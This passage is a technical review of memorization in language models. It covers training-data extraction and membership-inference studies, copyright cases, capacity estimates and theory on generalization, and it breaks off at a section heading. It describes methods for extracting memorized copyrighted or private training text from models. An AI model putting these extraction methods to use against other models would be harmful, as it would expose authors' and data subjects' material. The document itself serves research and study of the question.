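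This test requires a copy of the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much text someone could recover without one. They prompted nine open models with short random snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the training data for every run of 50 tokens in the output. Depending on the model, 0.16 to 1.44 percent of the generated tokens were part of a run copied from the training data.

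A billion tokens of output was far too little to estimate how much training text could be recovered from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Using a statistical extrapolation from that sample, Nasr and colleagues predicted at least 3.6 million different 50-token sequences. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million.

Nasr and colleagues also compared random prompting with prefix prompting on the same passages. Random prompting recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 passages that the model could complete from a prefix, plus 618 that it couldn't. They suspected that the prefix test had missed the 618 because it used only greedy decoding.

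### The probability of a passage

Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Given a 50-token prefix, the model produced the next 36 tokens correctly. It ranked the correct 37th token second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. If greedy decoding had chosen the correct token there, it would have reproduced the rest of the passage.

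Chatbots and other applications usually sample tokens according to their probabilities instead. With sampling, Pythia produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2 percent of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability that sampling produces the passage. They don't have to generate any text for this, because the model computes the probability in a single pass over the passage. If the probability is p, the chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is

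1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Pythia example, 17 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success.

A probability of 16.2 percent corresponds to a code length of 2.6 bits, while 50 tokens of ordinary text take about 150 bits at 3 bits per token. The conversion is approximate because these studies sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which slightly raises those tokens' probabilities.

Later studies usually count a passage as extracted if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.1 percent. For 50 tokens, this corresponds to a code length of about 10 bits, and the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent (as a geometric mean). If every token has a probability of 90 percent, the probability of all 50 is about 0.5 percent.

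### Nearly exact copies

An exact test rejects a copied page if one space is in the wrong place. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, Conference on Language Modeling, 2026) also accepts continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. It adds up the probabilities of all such continuations.

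Checking every near match of a passage is impossible in practice, because replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion variants with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Sampling would take about 100,000 attempts per passage to estimate a probability of 0.1 percent reliably. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the near matches left at the end. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a lower bound on the probability of a near match, because the search may discard some near matches.

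An older Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a 14 percent chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly and at least a 72 percent chance of producing text within five edits of it.

The table gives results for OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data:

| Accepted continuation | Greedy decoding | Sampling, with a probability of at least 0.1% |
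|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The most tolerant test found four times as many passages as the original test. But it matched almost none of 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained, so the extra matches aren't just a result of looser rules.

Tests that count only word-for-word matches miss more memorized text in larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, accepting near matches added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. About 80 percent of the added passages in the larger model could not have been reproduced exactly, because at least one original token was not among the model's 40 most probable choices. The differences were often in punctuation or spelling. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the book.

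### Comparison with text the model never saw

Morris and colleagues argue that extraction alone doesn't prove memorization, because a good model can sometimes produce text it hasn't stored, such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply that extraction can prove memorization if researchers compare the results with text that the model can't have memorized. To show why the comparison is needed, they used a deliberately extreme case in which they asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage from the prompt. The model repeated new passages as reliably as passages from its training data, so its success was no evidence of memorization.

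Their test uses unseen passages of the same kind and length as the training passages. It gives both the same type of prompt and measures how probable each correct continuation is. For every training passage, they compute

(1 + number of unseen passages with at least the same probability) ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. They call a training passage memorized only if this value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.1 percent. If the two sets of passages are truly comparable, the limit is also the highest chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorized.

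One test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With greedy decoding and continuations of only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5 percent of the training passages word for word. It also completed 1.8 percent of the unseen passages, so studies that use such short continuations can seriously overstate memorization. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones, which supports the results of earlier 50-token studies.

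Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 with newer books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the newer books, then looked for the most probable 50-token continuation in each. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probabilities of these continuations were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, after rounding up. The usual threshold of 0.1 percent is therefore much too strict as a test of memorization for long passages.

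That corresponds to code lengths of about 70 to 90 bits. A passage from the older book with a code length of 50 bits is therefore easier for the model to predict than anything in the new book, but it is still far above the 10-bit limit for extraction. The model has stored part of the information in the passage, just as the models in Morris and colleagues' experiments partly memorized some random sequences.

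Counted this way, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The comparison used only one book per author, which doesn't establish an error rate, but the results are fairly robust. When Cooper and colleagues raised the thresholds 100,000-fold, the first three figures fell only to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent.

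Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could recover 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7 percent if near matches count. A model may therefore have stored much of a text even if the extraction rate is low.

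### Random samples and single books

An average over random passages estimates how much of a whole collection a model can reproduce, but it is a poor guide to any particular book. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used for training. The figure would be the same whether the model had stored 0.6 percent of every book or all of about 1,200 books and none of the others.

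Results for a single book can't be scaled up to the collection either, especially since researchers tend to choose famous books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured 200 books from Books3 separately, running over 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

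For each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting about every 10 characters. They gave the model the first half of each passage as a prefix and counted the second half as reproduced if the model's probability of generating it word for word was at least 0.1 percent. They then computed the book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one reproduced half.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. But for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the coverage for Llama 3.1 70B was 96.3 percent. The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, at higher thresholds:

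| Book | Model | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

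All three models were trained on Books3, so a model doesn't necessarily memorize a book just because it's in the training data. Models probably memorize popular books more because other websites quote or copy them. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages from the Coates book, such as verses from the King James Bible.

Size doesn't explain all the differences between models. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B but 4 to 6 percent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those developers haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so their models may have been trained on less of the book. Among Meta's own models, newer versions typically memorized more than older ones of about the same size.

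Some of the low figures are due to short prefixes. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* for Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. Coverage of other books hardly changed, and no unique passages from books published after the model's training exceeded the threshold, even with long prefixes.

All of these tests use real text from the book as prompts, so high coverage doesn't prove that anyone could extract the whole book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested this directly with *Harry Potter*. Given the first few words, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, although the researchers had to insert chapter headings where the model tended to stop. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, not representative of most of the books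 they tested.

Researchers have also recovered long passages of books from deployed chatbots, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

### The storage cost of one book

A book of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of the first *Harry Potter* book, takes about 300,000 bits (less than 40 kilobytes) at 3 bits per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model has a capacity of 252 billion bits, so the book takes up about a millionth of it. Even if capacity were only 0.5 bits per parameter, the book would take up less than a hundred-thousandth.

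The model therefore can't store all its training data, but it has room for any given book, and probably for all of Books3. If the collection's books average 100,000 tokens, they take 60 billion bits, about a quarter of the model's capacity. Lack of space for these books alone can't explain why the model has memorized so few of them. A more likely explanation is that most of them appeared only a few times among trillions of other tokens, while the experiments that filled models with random text or facts needed hundreds or thousands of exposures.

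Nasr and colleagues recovered nearly a gigabyte of memorized training text from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model and concluded that such text takes up about 10 percent of its capacity. However, they compared the raw size of the text with the size of the compressed model. A gigabyte of text is about 250 million tokens, which compress to 0.75 billion bits at 3 bits per token, or 3 to 4 percent of a capacity of 22 billion bits. The true share could be close to a tenth, though, because their random prompts missed nearly two-thirds of the passages that the model could complete from a prefix.

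Extraction rates can't be converted into storage in the same way. On random passages with long prefixes, the same GPT-Neo model did 5 percentage points better than GPT-2. Five percent of the Pile is about 41 GB, which would take some 31 billion bits to store, more than the model's estimated capacity. Repetition probably explains the discrepancy. A software license that appears a thousand times in the training data is a thousand times as likely to be sampled as one that appears once, but the model has to store it only once.

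### Copyright

If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, distributing the model could infringe copyright even if nobody extracts the text. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet decided whether weights can be a copy in this sense.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, and found that OpenAI's ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. In a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the High Court in London found that an image generator did not contain copies of the pictures in its training data.

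In July 2026, GEMA won a separate case in Munich against the music generator Suno, which the court ordered to pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works with some loss of detail, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter*. The parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to recover probably wouldn't count as a copy, although the model has stored information about them. Lemley and Cooper consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the US cases.

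## What models do when the data exceed their capacity

Once a model has no capacity left to store individual training texts, it can lower its loss further only by using what the texts have in common. Morris and colleagues suggest that language models memorize until their capacity is full and then generalize for this reason. Their experiments with ordinary text fit this account fairly well, but other experiments show that a model can fail to generalize when its data exceed its capacity, and can generalize with much of its capacity unused.

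### Memorization of ordinary text

Morris and colleagues repeated their random-text experiments with FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. They cut the pages into sequences of 64 tokens and removed duplicates again, because 1 to 2 percent of sequences that short are copies of one another.

Total unintended memorization at first grew with the amount of data, as it had with random text. It levelled off near the models' measured capacity, then fell as the data grew further. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models replace details of single texts with patterns that are useful for many texts.

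Part of the fall in measured memorization comes from the measurement method. One reference model was the same size as the tested model and was trained on the whole data set. At the largest data set size, the tested model is practically the same as this reference, so its measured memorization has to be close to zero. The other reference was the model that predicted the text best, which could be much larger. Details that a small model has stored about a text don't count as memorization until it predicts that text better than the large model does. We therefore can't tell from the falling curve how many bits about particular texts the small model still holds.

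The test loss, measured on new text, doesn't depend on a reference model. It rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the training set exceeded it, at around 100,000 sequences. Researchers call this pattern double descent. As the model or the data set grows, the test loss falls, rises to a peak, and falls again. The peak tends to occur where a model can only just fit its training data.

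The position of the peak supports the idea that capacity matters. But Morris and colleagues also found double descent with random strings, which contain nothing to generalize. New random tokens take at least 11 bits each on average, so the second descent can only bring the loss back towards that level. A model near its capacity makes confident wrong predictions about new strings, and with more data it goes back to guessing. On web text, by contrast, the loss falls because the model gets better at predicting new text.

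Extraction also declined as the training set grew. With very small training sets, the models correctly completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. When the sets were large, they completed training sequences correctly barely more often than they did 10,000 sequences they had never seen, so Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to generalization.

There were exceptions to that average. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could hold, reproduced a whole Japanese sequence from a single token. Seventeen of its twenty most memorized sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, languages that were rare in the mostly English data.

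### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Extraction misses texts that a model has only partly memorized. Morris and colleagues therefore also tried membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. They count a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. They report an F1 score, which in this set-up is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. In some cases the score was 0.97 even though they couldn't extract a single sequence.

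The score falls along an S-shaped curve as the data grow:

F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ σ(c₂ (data ÷ capacity + c₃)))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and the three constants come from a fit to the experiments. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its constants and predictions only make sense in this form.) For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 171 million training sequences (7 tokens per parameter), the curve predicted a score of 0.55, and Morris and colleagues measured 0.546 when they trained it. The fit was worse in the steep middle of the curve, where a model with 124 million parameters scored 0.66 instead of the predicted 0.75.

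At 16 tokens per parameter, the ratio for Kimi K2, the predicted score is practically 0.5. A single text may still leave a trace in such a model, since a loss cutoff is a weak test. Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them.

Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) trains many models on different random halves of a data set, then compares the losses on a given text between models that were trained on it and models that weren't. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models for this purpose, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

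With 20 training tokens per parameter and one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across models. This is clearly better than guessing, at a ratio where the simple attack's curve has flattened out. Repeating the data made detection easier. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over its data and 0.74 after two passes over half as much data.

A text that an attacker can identify as training data may still be impossible to extract in practice. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked highest for one model, 713 were training texts, but even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 percent confidence. The attack may also work less well in use than in tests. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that its precision drops substantially for models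 trained with good protection against overfitting, especially when few of the candidates are training examples.

### The trace of a single exposure

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much one exposure to a document changes a model trained with a real developer's recipe. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published the exact order of the training data. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training, replacing some of the original text with several thousand other documents. To choose these, they matched candidates in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly picked one from each pair. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was not trained on the inserted documents.

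Across 4,832 pairs of new documents, one exposure reduced code length by an average of 0.032 bits per token. The simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.52. Comparison with the institute's model raised the AUC to 0.77, but an attacker who accepted false alarms for 1 percent of the other documents would catch only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs and a close reference model, a statistical test has an 80 percent chance of showing that the model trained on the collection.

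Even a saving as small as 0.032 bits per token is far more than the model could keep for its whole training text. OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter its capacity is roughly 0.001 bits per training token. The model must therefore lose most of what a typical exposure adds, and Banaei and colleagues observed this loss. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run had kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end.

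Repeated documents left a much stronger trace. The table gives the results for scientific papers from arXiv:

| Exposures | Bits saved per token | Papers detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.057 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.116 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.230 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs, but the saving per token grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, up to the maximum of 32.

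Training on the inserted papers also improved the model's predictions of other papers. Its code length for arXiv papers it had not been trained on fell by 0.061 bits per token, nearly twice the extra saving on a paper it had been trained on once. So about two-thirds of the improvement on an inserted paper came from what it had in common with other papers. We would expect this of an overfull model that generalizes, but the experiment doesn't show that lack of space was the cause.

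### Overfull models that learn no rule

Filling a model's memory isn't enough to make it generalize. Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, and once the models reached capacity, they couldn't predict the rest of the data because it had no pattern to learn.

When the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model can't memorize everything, but that alone doesn't show that it has learned a regularity instead. It may predict part of the data badly. It can learn a regularity only if the data contain one and training can discover it. Discovery can depend on the training settings, since the models of Basareh and colleagues saved space on rule-governed facts only when those settings were well tuned.

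### Generalizing with room to spare

The opposite case, in which a model has enough capacity to memorize its training labels but still generalizes, has been familiar since Zhang and colleagues published *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* in 2017. They replaced all the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with random ones. Standard image networks still learned the assigned label for over 90 percent of the training pictures. The same kinds of network generalize well when the labels are real.

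Song and Ye tested this more directly with small transformers and division modulo a prime number p. In this arithmetic, a ÷ b is the whole number from 0 to p − 1 whose product with b leaves a remainder of a when divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained each model on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half.

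A model could memorize the training answers or learn a method that also works on new problems. For p = 107 there are 5,671 training answers of 6.8 bits each, or about 38,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for these models, so memorizing all the answers should take about 49,000 parameters. As the models grew, they went through three regimes:

- The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the test problems.
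- Medium-sized models solved new problems as soon as they could solve the training problems.
- Larger models memorized the training answers first and solved new problems only later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

Many of the medium-sized models were large enough to memorize the answers, which suggests that a lack of space didn't cause them to generalize. For p = 107, a model with 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many as memorization should require, generalized without delay in at least one of ten runs.

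Song and Ye explain this by comparing how fast a model learns the method with how fast it can memorize answers. They measured how many passes over the data a model needs to solve 99 percent of the test problems, and how many it needs to memorize the same number of random answers. Larger models need fewer passes for both, but the number needed for memorizing drops faster. Models that learn the method sooner than they could memorize the answers should generalize at once, and larger ones should memorize first.

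Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times are equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which delayed generalization became consistent. The order of the primes therefore matched well, but the actual sizes were about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye found that this gap changes with the training settings.

Capacity still has an effect, because it determines how long memorizing takes. The number of passes was approximately

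12 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the random answers fill. If they fill a tenth of it, the formula gives about 37 passes. If they fill half, it gives about 3,100. A model can have twice the room it needs and still memorize so slowly that it learns the general method first.

### Why the measured capacity was only 0.785 bits

This figure is less than a quarter of the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found, although Song and Ye adapted their method. No experiments isolate the cause, but the training set-up suggests several likely reasons. Song and Ye used strong weight decay (1.0) and dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of certain values at each step, and both make exact storage harder. They also stopped training after at most 5,000 passes through the data, while Morris and colleagues made more than 100,000 passes through their smaller data sets.

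The tasks also differ. Song and Ye counted only one answer for every four input tokens, and the model had to look up that answer from a random combination of inputs, whereas Morris and colleagues counted nearly every token of a sequence. Lookup tasks also gave lower values in the experiments with facts.

The low figure doesn't weaken the result about spare room. The figure is the amount that models of this type stored under the same training settings, so if their true capacity is higher, the medium-sized models had even more space to memorize the answers.

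### Speed at first, capacity in the long run

Earlier work on another task suggested that whether a model memorizes or generalizes depends on which it learns to do faster. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a small transformer a list of labeled items and asked for the label of one of them. The model could memorize each item's label during training or learn to copy it from the list, which also works for new items. It memorized when there were far fewer than 10,000 different items and learned to copy when there were far more.

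Nguyen and Reddy found that memorizing and copying develop almost independently in different parts of the network. More items make memorizing slower, so copying has time to develop first. With certain settings and much longer training, the same network went on to memorize the items and lost the ability to copy, so it had enough capacity to memorize them. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity can be the deciding limit in other network designs.

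Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both effects in one model. They trained it on sequences from K random processes, each with its own table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model could memorize the K tables and work out which one applied, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it, which also works for new processes. The outcome depended on K:

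| Number of processes | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes the tables and never learns the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns the general method first, then memorizes the tables if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | Learns the general method and keeps it |

The lower boundary depends on how quickly the network learns the general method compared with how quickly it memorizes. When Gibson, Cui and Reddy slowed the learning of the general method without changing the network's design, the boundary doubled. When they made memorizing easier by telling the network which process it was seeing, the boundary rose tenfold. The upper boundary, by contrast, seems to be a limit on how many tables the network can represent and retrieve. Its value is extrapolated because the switch to memorizing takes too long to observe near the boundary.

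These results help explain why the models trained on web text began to generalize only when the data no longer fit. If Morris and colleagues kept their schedule of a million steps, each of 100,000 sequences appeared about 20,000 times, which gave even slow memorization time to finish. Large language models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, and their training text is far larger than their capacity. If they behave like the small ones, they start to generalize early in training because memorizing is too slow, and more training doesn't undo this because the data can't all fit.

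### Why rare examples can be worth memorizing

All of this treats memorization as the alternative to generalization. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model sometimes has to memorize training examples in order to do well on new ones. He defines the memorization of an example's label as

P(correct label, trained on all the data) − P(correct label, trained without this example)

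If a model labels a picture correctly 95 percent of the time when the picture is in its training set and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, the value is 0.75.

Feldman assumes that data consist of many small groups, such as pictures of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a training set of n examples contains exactly one example from each of many groups. If such a group makes up about one in n of all cases, it will probably appear again, and memorizing the example's label will help. If the group is much rarer, memorizing the label probably won't help. You can't tell from a single example how rare its group is, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the labels of all these single examples, including those that won't be useful.

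The cost of not doing so appears in a lower bound on the expected error:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

The factor τ depends on how common the rare groups are. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 groups, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their groups. A model that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. For ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15 percent.

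Training methods that protect privacy provide some evidence, because they limit how much a model can depend on any single example. Feldman cites a study in which such a method reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. These methods also add noise, so the limit on memorization may not account for the whole drop. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), evidence from both images and language supports the theory, but it is unclear how far the mathematical results apply to typical data sets.

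A language model might store much more than a short label. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to whole examples. In one of the paper's tasks, each example is a string of d binary digits that belongs to a group. Strings in the same group have the same values at some positions and random values at the rest. A learner that has seen only one string from a group can't tell which positions matter, so it has to remember nearly the whole string to recognize the next member.

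For this task, and for a simplified version of next-token prediction, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must provably store information proportional to n × d, the size of the whole data set. Much of this information describes the random positions, which are irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for some problems in which only one training example is relevant.

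A language model whose training text is hundreds of times larger than its capacity can't store information in proportion to its data. If natural text resembled these tasks, the model would have to lose accuracy on whatever it had seen only once. This fits the low scores of small models on obscure facts. But the resemblance is limited, because Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. Texts on different subjects share English grammar, for example, so learning it from common subjects helps with rare ones.

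Memorization and generalization therefore compete for space, but they aren't opposites. The Japanese sequence that Morris and colleagues' model stored so well may have been one of its few sources of information about Japanese. Brown and colleagues also show that in some of their tasks, even a learner with unlimited room has to memorize less as the data grow, because more examples from a group reveal which details matter.

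## What the gap proves: regularities shared across texts

The gap between the amount of training text and a model's capacity proves that the model has learned something general only if it also predicts that text well. If the model's predictions can compress the whole text by far more bits than its parameters contain, stored passages can account for only a small part of the savings.

### Bits saved and bits stored

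We measure the model's savings against a baseline code. A simple one uses only the frequency of each token, so "the" gets a short code in every context and a rare name gets a long one.

Such a code needs about 11 bits per token. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, calculated an upper limit of 11.3 bits for web pages split into GPT-2's tokens. This limit includes a penalty for the size of the frequency table, but the table is tiny compared with the 9 billion tokens of text, so the penalty probably adds a few tenths of a bit at most. The figure for Llama 3 may be slightly higher because its vocabulary is larger.

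Llama 3 8B needs 2.6 to 3.4 bits per token, according to the measurements above. A formula based on DeepMind's experiments with Chinchilla gives a similar value. With the constants that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the loss in natural logarithms is

1.69 + (49 million ÷ parameters)^0.339 + (1.49 billion ÷ training tokens)^0.285

For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token. The model therefore saves about 8 bits per token compared with the frequency code, or 7 bits as a cautious estimate.

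At 7 bits per token, the savings on 15 trillion tokens add up to 105 trillion bits. The parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contain 0.128 trillion bits, so each of those bits saves an average of 820 bits of training text.

A bit that stores part of a passage saves about one bit each time the passage occurs. If the model used all its parameters to store passages that occur only once, it would save 0.128 trillion bits, or about 0.1 percent of the total savings. Nearly all the savings must therefore come from information that helps in many places. This includes grammar and spelling, but also common facts and the text of a software license that appears on a thousand pages.

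Exact copies can't explain much of the result. If half of the training tokens were repeats and we ignored all the savings on them, each bit in the parameters would still save 410 bits. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues also supports this conclusion. One exposure to a document saved their model only 0.032 bits per token on that document, less than half a percent of 7 bits.

### The proof

Let Q be the baseline and P a model, each assigning a probability to every possible text x. The model's saving on x is log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x)) bits. Suppose Q generated the text, so there are no further regularities to find.

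1. The average of P(x) ÷ Q(x) over texts drawn from Q is at most 1, because multiplying each ratio by Q(x) and adding up gives the sum of P(x).
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 2ˢ with a probability of at most 2⁻ˢ. One particular model therefore saves s bits or more with at most that probability.
3. There are at most 2ᵂ models that W bits can describe. The chance that any of them saves W + k bits or more is at most 2ᵂ × 2⁻⁽ᵂ⁺ᵏ⁾ = 2⁻ᵏ.

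For example, 3 bits can specify any one of eight ways of predicting coin tosses. If the coin is fair, the chance that any of the eight saves 13 bits or more is below one in a thousand, however many tosses there are.

The third step covers every possible setting of the parameters, so it doesn't matter that training chooses the setting after seeing the text. The program that runs the model should also count towards W if its designers adapted it to the text, but it is tiny compared with the parameters. It also doesn't matter that the baseline's frequencies come from the training text. If a different frequency table generated the text, the fitted table would still give the text at least as high a probability, so using the fitted table can't increase the model's savings.

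For Llama 3 8B, k is about 105 trillion, so the probability is practically zero. We already knew that people don't write by drawing tokens from a frequency table, but the proof is useful because it shows that W bits of parameters can save little more than W bits on text with no regularities beyond the baseline.

Loss on new text is simpler evidence of generalization, but trillions of training tokens may include a near copy of almost any test text. The savings argument avoids this problem because it uses only the training text.

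### The conclusion depends on the baseline

Savings over a token-frequency code show that the model also uses other regularities. The savings alone don't identify those regularities, since a table of common word pairs would also beat the frequency code.

A weak baseline makes the savings look larger, but they are then weaker evidence that the model has learned regularities shared across texts. If the baseline gave all 128,000 tokens the same probability, each token would take 17 bits to encode. Llama 3 8B would save around 14 of those bits, but a frequency table alone would save about 6.

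To prove more, we need a better baseline, which the model must still beat by more bits than its parameters contain. For Llama 3 8B, the required margin is only 0.128 trillion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens = 0.0085 bits per token. The table gives the margin for other models and their savings over token frequencies at 7 bits per token. It uses the 4-bit release for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16 bits per parameter for the others.

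| Model | Parameters (trillion bits) | Savings (trillion bits) | Bits saved per bit of parameters | Margin required per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.128 | 105 | 820 | 0.0085 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 231 | 33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 | 109 | 17 | 0.42 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 31 |

The argument fails for Megatron-Turing NLG because its parameters contain more bits than the model saved in encoding its training data. The model still learned general patterns, since it needed only 2.7 bits per token on held-out text. Its raw size greatly overstates how much information it took from its training data.

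The result can depend on the amount of text, even for the same model. Any compressor can serve as the baseline, because a compressed file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. In the experiment by Delétang and colleagues, a small model with 3.2 million parameters saved 0.15 GB over gzip on one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Its parameters take up only 0.0064 GB, so it saved about 24 bits for each bit of parameters, which proves that it reuses what it has learned. Chinchilla saved 0.24 GB on the same text, but its parameters take up 140 GB, so one gigabyte is too little text to prove this for Chinchilla.

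If Chinchilla kept the same lead over gzip on more text, its compressed output and parameters together would match the size of gzip's output at about 580 GB of text. The parameters of Llama 3 8B are only 0.03 percent of the size of its raw training text.

### A guarantee for new text

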